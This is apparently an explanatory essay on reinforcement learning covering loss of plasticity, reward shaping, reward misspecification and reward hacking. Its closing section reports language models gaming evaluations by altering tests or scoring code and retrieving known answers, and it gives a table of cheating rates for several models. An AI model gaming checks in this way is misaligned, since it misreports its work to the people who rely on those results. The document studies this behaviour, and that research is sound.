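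In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used long sequences of tasks to demonstrate the second problem. In each task, an image network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. It classified up to 88% of test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear model, and with some settings it did worse. The tasks had not become harder, and the researchers tested the network on each task straight after training, so forgetting could not explain the decline.

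They found the same problem in reinforcement learning, using PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk. When they changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. When the friction never changed, performance still collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. A reinforcement learning agent's data change whenever its behaviour changes, so even a fixed task can require continual learning.

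Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning that they almost never produced an output. The rest had become less varied, and the weights had grown. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding fresh units. After each ordinary update, it revises an estimate of how much each unit contributes:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output and the $w_{ik}$ are the weights of its connections to the next layer. At a slow, fixed rate, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest $u_i$ and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the network's output at first, and protects the unit from another reset for a while. In one experiment, it reset about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates.

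With this change, the image networks kept their ability to learn, and the robot on the unchanging floor kept improving for all 50 million steps. In the robot experiments, the weights were also pulled slightly towards zero, because otherwise the results depended heavily on the settings. This older technique alone prevented much of the damage in several experiments.

### Why resetting a network can help

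Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training an agent too heavily on its earliest experience can damage its ability to learn afterwards. They collected 100 time steps of data from a simulated four-legged robot, updated its network 100,000 times on only that data, and then resumed normal training. The agent still had not recovered almost a million time steps later.

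They then showed that the problem was the agent's network, not the experience it had collected. An agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly, but a new network that started with that agent's stored experience quickly approached the best possible performance.

Their remedy was to periodically reset the last layers of the network to random weights while keeping the replay buffer. This raised SPR's interquartile mean from 0.38 to 0.48 on Atari 100k and SAC's from 501 to 656 on simulated control tasks. The agents usually recovered from each reset within a few thousand steps. BBF later used the same idea. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of Dohare and colleagues' study, suggested that loss of plasticity might be the cause of the primacy bias.

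A reset restores an agent's ability to learn by making it forget, and it works because the agent can relearn from stored experience. Nikishin and colleagues found that performance dropped greatly when they also emptied the replay buffer, which holds that experience. The method suits a two-hour Atari game, but an agent that ran for years might be unable to store everything it had learned from, let alone retrain on it after every reset.

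### Whether agents must keep learning

Sutton, one of Dohare's co-authors, believes that agents must learn continually from their own experience. In July 2026 he left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies and founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student, to build such agents. He considers current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and thinks they need fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

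Sutton and Javed base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis, which they discuss in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Under this hypothesis, the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always approximate, and the agent has to keep updating it as its circumstances change. Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

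Dohare and colleagues' experiments don't establish that last claim. They tested the image networks on the current task, or kept training them on the old classes, to study plasticity separately from forgetting. Continual backpropagation could even cause forgetting. A unit that matters only for an old task produces little output during a new one, so its estimated contribution falls by 1% per update. After 500 updates, less than 1% of the original estimate remains, and the unit becomes a candidate for replacement. Sutton may have further ideas for protecting such units, but the algorithm alone does not reliably identify them.

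Most developers avoid continual learning. They freeze a network's weights before release, as Dohare and colleagues describe, and when they have a lot of new data, they usually train a new network on the old and new data together. This avoids both forgetting and loss of plasticity, but for a large language model it can cost millions of dollars each time.

Some researchers who work on large models also take the problem seriously. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge was asked what technical obstacle could keep AI from transforming the world by 2036. His default answer was poor generalisation combined with a failure to solve continual learning, but he thought this outcome unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice.

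An agent can also adapt without changing its network's weights, as AdA did by using its memory. Li and colleagues did this by searching for a better task code after attaching a 4 kg load to their humanoid's torso. With its original policy, the loaded robot lost its balance on one leg within five seconds, even though training had varied the mass of its body parts. With the new task code and the same network, it balanced for more than 15 seconds. Training had not fully prepared the robot for the load, as the big world hypothesis would predict, but it could adapt without the changes to network weights that cause forgetting.

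## Why reward functions are hard to write

An agent that can switch between goals still needs someone to state each new goal, usually by writing a reward function. Chen called this intractable, but the complaint combines three separate difficulties. A reward that describes the task correctly may come too rarely for the agent to learn from it. If the task has several aims, the designer has to decide how much of one to give up for another. For a few tasks, no reward function of the usual kind exists.

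### Rewards for partial progress

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The obvious reward is 1 when the brick is in place and 0 otherwise. This reward specifies the task correctly, but an arm that moves at random almost never stacks a brick within an attempt of 150 steps (7.5 seconds), so the agent learned nothing. Popov and colleagues then added rewards for partial progress.

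| Reward | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| 1 for stacking | Nothing |
| The same, plus 0.25 for lifting the brick | To grasp the brick, but very slowly |
| The same, plus 0.125 for reaching the brick | To grasp the brick quickly, but not to stack it |
| The same, plus rewards that rise smoothly as the hand nears the first brick and as the first brick nears the second | The whole task |

Popov and colleagues failed several times before they found a reward function that worked. One agent learned a grip that was useless for stacking. Another kept holding the brick, because letting go would have lost it the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. A third flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. According to Irpan, the reward was based on the height of the brick's bottom face, which also rises when the brick tips over. Irpan thought it was sometimes necessary to adjust a reward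 until such behaviour disappeared, but had never learned anything from doing it.

A reward meant to encourage progress can lead an agent to delay reaching its goal. Suppose an agent starts five steps from its goal. It earns 1 point for each step towards the goal, nothing for a step away, and 10 for arriving, which ends the episode. Walking straight there earns 15 points. Pacing back and forth for 100 steps earns 50, because half of those steps are towards the goal. If the episode can last 100 steps, the best policy is to pace for as long as possible and arrive at step 99, for a total of 62 points.

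### Shaping that leaves the task unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to add rewards for progress without this side effect. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

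In the example, let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the goal, and let $\gamma = 1$. A step towards the goal now earns 1 point and a step away costs 1 point, so pacing back and forth earns nothing. Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, all the potentials in between cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent starts at a potential of −5 and the goal has a potential of 0, so shaping adds exactly 5 points to every route to the goal and can't change which one is best. For this to hold in general, the potential must be zero wherever an episode can end, including when time runs out.

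Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward makes a worse policy look best in some environment. They traced several known failures to such rewards, including one that led a simulated cyclist to ride in circles.

The theorem shows how to avoid changing the task, but a potential also has to help the agent learn. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding these rewards has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at $\Phi$, so a good potential is a good first guess at the value function. If $\Phi$ is the value function of the best policy, the best action in any state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. This potential is ideal, but a designer who knew it would already have solved the task.

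In practice, designers use rough measures of progress, such as distance to the goal, which can mislead the agent. If a wall stands between the agent and the goal, a potential based on straight-line distance penalises the agent's first steps around the wall. The best policy still goes around it, but the agent may take longer to find that policy than it would without shaping. In the Lego task, the distance from the hand to the brick is easy to calculate in a simulator, but a formula for whether a grip will allow stacking is much harder to write.

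Designers can also keep the correct reward and make it easier to find. Popov and colleagues started some attempts partway through the task, at random points along the path of a controller that could already do it. With these starting points and a reward only for stacking, every agent learned the task within a million steps, a tenth of the upper limit they give for learning from the usual starting position. They note that a person's demonstrations could supply the starting points instead. The HIL-SERL robots also learned from a reward only for success, with the help of demonstrations and corrections. Demonstrations can therefore make a sparse reward much less of an obstacle.

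### Putting many aims into one number

Driving has no test of success as simple as whether a Lego brick is in place. A good trip is quick, safe, legal, comfortable and cheap, and it doesn't endanger or annoy anyone else on the road. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians will disagree about how much each matters. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined how researchers had dealt with this in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the papers closely, mostly by corresponding with the researchers.

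At least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the middle of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. Such a penalty would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of these 13 were among the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight papers that used them explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or gave any guarantee that it left the best policy unchanged.

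Knox and colleagues then compared a trip in which the car crashes halfway with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the car to stay parked. The researchers could calculate the total reward for both trips under nine of the reward functions, and seven gave the crash a higher total. This can easily happen when a reward function gives points for progress. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip and loses 4 points for a crash. Crashing halfway earns 5 − 4 = 1 point, while staying parked earns 0.

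A stricter test asks how safely a car must drive before the reward favours driving over staying parked. Let $p$ be the proportion of trips on which the car arrives safely. The break-even point is where

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes halfway})$$

Here $G$ is the total reward for a trip. If the penalty for a crash is 20 points instead of 4, the three totals are 0, 10 and −15, and $p$ is 0.6. The car then completes 60 of every 100 trips and crashes on the other 40, or once every 20 km. At 1 point per kilometre, driving breaks even when the number of kilometres per crash equals the crash penalty. A designer who would accept only one crash per million kilometres must therefore set the penalty at a million points.

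Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have favoured driving over not driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the rewards came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The teenager's crash rate is only a rough estimate, but even if it were wrong by a factor of a hundred, all nine rewards would still favour driving when the car crashed more often than the teenager.

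The researchers may have kept the penalties low for a good reason. An untrained car crashes constantly, so with a penalty of a million points it would quickly learn not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the car improves. With either solution, the true reward still describes the task, and the low penalty is only a temporary aid to learning. If researchers write down only the reward with the low penalty, they never state how safe the car should be.

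Even with the right penalty for crashes, a designer would have to decide how to weigh the other aims. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every aim in money, so that each weight has a meaning people can debate. But they knew of no established method for measuring how well a reward reflects the interests of the people it affects. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still lists conflicting objectives as a problem for driving, along with the need to adapt to the region, weather and type of road.

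### Tuning rewards by trial and error

Without a better method, designers usually adjust the reward until the trained agent behaves acceptably. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had done this. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had done the same. Booth and colleagues suspected that designers were fitting their rewards to a particular algorithm, and tested this in a small grid game.

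The game has food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function for this game assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The reward function that matches the true score gives 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

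Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. One reward kept the agent fed for about 94,000 steps of training with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with 0.99. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Another reward kept the agent fed for about 139,000 steps with a version of DQN, but only 15,000 with A2C. A reward may therefore work well only with the settings its designer happened to use.

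The researchers also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the game, choose an algorithm and train the best agent they could in an hour. The results were poor for such a simple game:

- 97% of participants added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.
- 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water.
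- 15 of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts had overfitted it. They had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

The last result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Participants tried about four rewards each, so with three algorithms, a rejected reward had many chances to outperform the chosen one on at least one algorithm. The participants were also mostly students, working quickly on a single game. The finding that 53% of the rewards were wrong is stronger evidence because it depends only on each reward's best policy, not on how well an algorithm learned.

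The participants' comments help explain these mistakes. Most participants ranked the four situations from best to worst and assigned rewards to match. One chose 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. With these rewards, an agent that keeps drinking at the water earns 0.3 at every step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only about a 39% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty again, so the best policy is to drink forever and never eat. The participant chose values that look reasonable for each moment separately, but the agent maximises the total reward. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time.

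Designers can check some properties of a reward before training. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes language-model agents that search for information and receive a score for their answer, plus a bonus for finding useful documents. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and the bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a perfect answer always earns more than a worthless one, however good the search was. The researchers chose this weight partly by testing how different weights changed the ranking of answers across thousands of saved attempts. The weight is still a compromise, because an answer that scores 0.5 after a perfect search earns 0.75, more than an answer that scores 0.7 after a useless one.

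### Tasks that no reward can state

The designers of these driving and grid-game rewards could have written better ones. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that a suitable reward always exists, because any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a precise version of this idea for Markov rewards in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Markov rewards depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, and most of reinforcement learning uses them.

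Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any of the four directions will do. The state is the agent's position. A reward that accepts all four directions must make them equally good in every square, so an agent that keeps changing direction does as well as one that never does.

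In another of their examples, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. For instance, a robot might alternate between two rooms with a red tool and a blue tool. It must use a different tool in each room, but it doesn't matter which goes where. Using red in room 1 and blue in room 2 must earn more than using blue in both, so red must earn more than blue in room 1. Likewise, using blue in room 1 and red in room 2 must earn more than using red in both, so blue must earn more than red in room 1. No reward can satisfy both requirements.

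Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm for small, fully known environments that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. However, the designer has to provide the set of acceptable policies, and so must already know what the agent should do in every state. When they ran the algorithm on randomly chosen sets of policies, some sets had no suitable reward in nearly every setting they tried. Such cases are therefore common mathematically, but most random sets of policies don't correspond to anything a person would want.

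Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. They allow the discount factor to vary from step to step. A suitable reward then exists if, and only if, the preferences meet five conditions:

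- **Completeness:** for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** a designer who prefers A to B still does so when each is only one possible result of a gamble that is otherwise the same.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
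- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four conditions are the standard axioms of utility theory, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They are enough if the reward can depend on the agent's whole history, but such a reward could require unlimited memory. The fifth condition makes it possible to calculate the value $u$ of a history one step at a time:

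$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is the first step and $h$ is everything that follows it.

The robot with two tools breaks the fifth condition. After using red in room 1, it should prefer blue in room 2, and after using blue it should prefer red. The first step therefore reverses the later preference, but a factor between 0 and 1 can only weaken it. The designer can solve this by adding the last-used tool to the state and rewarding the robot for switching tools. Adding the agent's previous direction to the state solves the grid task in the same way.

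Memory doesn't solve every case. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service with at most a 1% chance of a crash. A fast route has a 2% risk and a slow one has none, so the company must choose the slow route. If the passenger cancels half the time, leaving the taxi parked, the fast route's overall risk falls to 1%, so the company should now choose it. The chance of cancellation is the same for both routes but changes the choice, which breaks independence. Bowling and colleagues show that strict limits of this kind can break continuity too. An ordinary reward can penalise risk, but it generally can't represent a limit on it.

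Psychologists have shown that people's choices often violate the axioms of utility theory. Bowling and colleagues respond that people's behaviour is separate from their goals, and they assume that goals can be stated rationally. That is a strong assumption for driving, where the people affected may not agree on how to rank comfort, delay and danger. Even so, impossibility theorems explain little of what goes wrong in practice. The driving rewards that favoured crashing over staying parked needed only a larger penalty for crashing, and a correct reward did exist for Booth and colleagues' game.

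### Whether reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that the abilities that make up intelligence, such as perception, memory, language and social skill, could all arise from maximising reward in a rich enough environment. People often confuse this claim with the reward hypothesis. A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals. The program AlphaZero learned tactics, openings and endgames when its only reward was for the result at the end of each game. Singh and his co-author Doina Precup also worked on Abel and colleagues' impossibility proof that year. The two papers don't conflict, because a reward can produce intelligence even if other goals have no suitable reward.

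Some critics rejected the hypothesis altogether. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called it so vague that it was almost meaningless, and Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argued that maximising reward doesn't explain abilities such as language and generalisation. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agreed that agents learn by maximising reward but objected to expressing that reward as a single number. They proposed giving agents a separate reward for each aim.

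One argument against using a single number as the reward is that a weighted sum can't select some reasonable compromises. Suppose three driving policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. With a weight of $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on safety, the totals are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no weights select the balanced policy. This objection applies only to weighted sums. A designer could instead reward each trip at its end with the lower of its two scores, which is still a single number and selects the balanced policy.

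A strict order of priority better supports Vamplew and colleagues' argument. If safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties, no finite penalty for a crash is large enough, because a small enough risk of one would still be worth taking to save time. Such a goal breaks the continuity condition. Separate rewards avoid this problem and can also express goals that no single Markov reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can characterise any set of policies that follow fixed rules. For the robot with two tools, one reward could count uses of the red tool and another uses of the blue one, and both totals would have to be above zero.

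Vamplew and colleagues' most practical argument is that separate rewards let the people responsible for the results choose the trade-offs. With a single reward, engineers have to fix the weights before training, although they may be neither experts in ethics nor responsible for the results. If the rewards are kept separate, an agent can learn several policies that balance the aims differently, and the people responsible can compare them, choose one and later change their minds. Successor features allow this kind of switch when the rewards are combined as a weighted sum. People would probably find it easier to choose between policies whose results they can see than to set weights and guess the results.

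The two sides mostly discuss different difficulties. Silver and colleagues hardly address whether an agent can learn from a rare reward, since they assume an agent that maximises reward well, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". They do accept that an agent with a very long life needs feedback along the way. They also suggest that the choice of reward may not matter much, because many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. This may be true of intelligence in general, but it doesn't help someone who wants a particular task done. In one of their examples, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to quarry stone, persuade people to help and found a company, but it would use its high intelligence only to collect pebbles.

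Vamplew and colleagues deal mainly with trade-offs between aims and with whether a reward can express the strict priority of one aim over another. They say less about learning from rare rewards, though they note that splitting a reward into parts can speed up learning. They also point out that a reward that would produce some behaviour may exist in theory even if no one can construct it, which is closer to the problem designers face. But their proposal still requires someone to define a correct measure of each aim. If a car's safety score ignores cyclists, none of the available policies will have been trained to protect them.

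## What agents do with a flawed reward

A designer who chooses the wrong measure may not find out until an agent has trained on it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI's researchers assumed a high score would mean a good race. But the agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

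Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent gets a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to reward shaping that was not potential-based, which made going in circles the best policy.

### Reward hacking and poor local optima

Irpan uses the term "reward hacking" only for strategies that earn more than the intended one, such as the boat's circling, which scores more than finishing. The simulated runner that travelled on its back falls outside this definition because running upright would have earned it more. It was stuck in a poor local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Irpan thought this kind of failure was more common.

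The two failures need different remedies. Better exploration might get the runner onto its feet, but it would only help the boat find a lagoon that yields more reward. A designer can often tell which failure has occurred by calculating the reward for the intended behaviour and comparing it with what the agent earned.

Some failures combine a flawed reward with poor exploration. One of Irpan's colleagues trained an agent to move around a room, where it mostly received negative rewards. Leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty, so the agent learned to leave at once. The designer had forgotten to penalise leaving, but the agent had also failed to find the positive rewards inside. Goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun, is a different problem because the reward there was correct.

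### When a proxy is safe to optimise

The reward that an agent trains on is usually a proxy for a true reward that the designer can't write down or measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

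$J$ is the expected return under each reward. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like an improvement but makes the true result worse.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of rooms earns more proxy reward than another while being worth less.

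That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first policy earns more proxy reward than the second (1 point versus 0.9), but its true value is lower (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable, meaning that no change of policy can raise the return from one while lowering the return from the other, only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. An agent that can adjust these frequencies slightly in any direction can give up a little of one reward for more of the other, unless both rewards increase in exactly the same direction. The result also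 holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

Skalse and colleagues concluded that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition that excludes lists with too little variety. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that distinguishes between them either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses that order. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result for learned world models.

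The definition is strict, because a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never find them. Skalse and colleagues admit that this is arguably too strict. A robot that learns to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so it does no harm if the proxy would give that policy a low score. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. This is closer to a designer's practical concern that training will make the agent worse.

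### Better agents and worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens as agents get better at maximising a flawed reward. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained networks of different sizes on each, and measured the true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

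| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger networks earn less true reward? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for accelerating too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of travel time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic rules | Too little weight on health | No | No |
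| Epidemic rules | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari's Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari's Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin doses | Health risk instead of financial cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway, and its proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop before the highway and never join it. Stopping a car can earn a higher reward even though its passengers never arrive. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting. If it merges and everyone slows to 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If it stays where it is and the others drive at 30, the average is 28.5.

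In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even for fully trained agents. A designer who checked the proxy against ordinary behaviour could therefore have found it reasonable. A proxy that is safe for one agent can also fail for another that trains longer. In Riverraid, underweighting smooth movement did no harm as networks got larger, but the true reward eventually fell with more training steps.

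Some of the five failures are more convincing than others. In the insulin task, the larger networks did reduce the patient's health risk, and counted as failures only because the extra insulin cost more than the avoided hospital visits saved. Many patients would prefer that policy. The traffic results are stronger evidence because the car never joins the road, which hardly anyone would want.

### Optimising against a learned reward

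Designers often replace a handwritten reward with a reward model, a network trained to predict people's judgements. A reward model is also a proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can safely be optimised for a reward model's score. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these choices, optimised a language model to score highly on the smaller models, and used the large model's score as the true reward.

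The true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the curve in terms of $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from where they started. They fitted one formula for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one:

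$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$R$ is the gain in true score. The constant $\alpha$ mainly determines the early gains, while $\beta$ determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel them. Both constants vary by method. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. At $d = 5$, the gain has fallen back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

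Random errors in the proxy explain only part of this. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of any gain in proxy score is then noise, so the true score rises half as fast as the proxy score but never falls. The fall in true score must therefore have another cause, such as answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

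Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the language model could move further before its answers got worse. The language model's size mattered much less. One with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same $d$ as one with 1.2 billion, and exploited the proxy about equally. This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks do more damage. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and both models could write competently from the start, whereas Pan and colleagues' smallest networks may have been unable to carry out the exploit.

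*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise-and-fall curve in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ did too, so the logarithm may not be essential.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule. If $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, the best possible gain is roughly proportional to

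$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Moving further from the starting point therefore helps only until $K$ reaches about $\log M$. After that, the comparisons contain too little information to identify better answers. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge, but these experiments, like Gao and colleagues', used a model in place of people, whose judgements are less consistent.

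### Language models that cheat on tests

Learned rewards still have odd side effects. Rogero (2026) recounts in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* how OpenAI used a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning them.

A program that checks answers is a proxy, just as a reward model is, though it may seem harder to fool. Code can pass a set of tests without being correct. *Truthgate* (2026) also points out that benchmarks such as SWE-bench run their tests on the files that the agent leaves behind, so the agent can change those files and sometimes the tests too. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that the newest models tried to raise their scores by altering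 tests or scoring code, and often succeeded.

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to score well by doing something unintended, such as recording an invalid sale to reach a quota. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings where such cheating was possible. The later model in each pair cheated more often, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, because some of the earlier models got too little done in the harder settings to cheat at all. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar pattern in small models, with cheats making up as much as 41% of the solutions that passed the visible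 tests after reinforcement learning.

Estimates of how often leading models cheat vary widely. METR gained access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026). It found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. Vaid tested 20,111 agents based on six leading models (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which ran each model through 25 scenarios.

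| Models | What the percentage measures | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading companies' internal models | Successful runs on METR's hardest tasks that involved cheating | 16% | Secure AI Now |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts on an early version of one benchmark that included an attempt to cheat | About 80% | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Successful solutions on a coding benchmark that retrieved a known answer | 63% | Rogero |
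| Six leading models | Agents that cheated without seeing others do so, after being told that passing the visible tests was enough | 33% | Vaid |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Scenarios in which the model gamed the scoring | 0.8% | Faisal |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | The same | 62.8% | Faisal |

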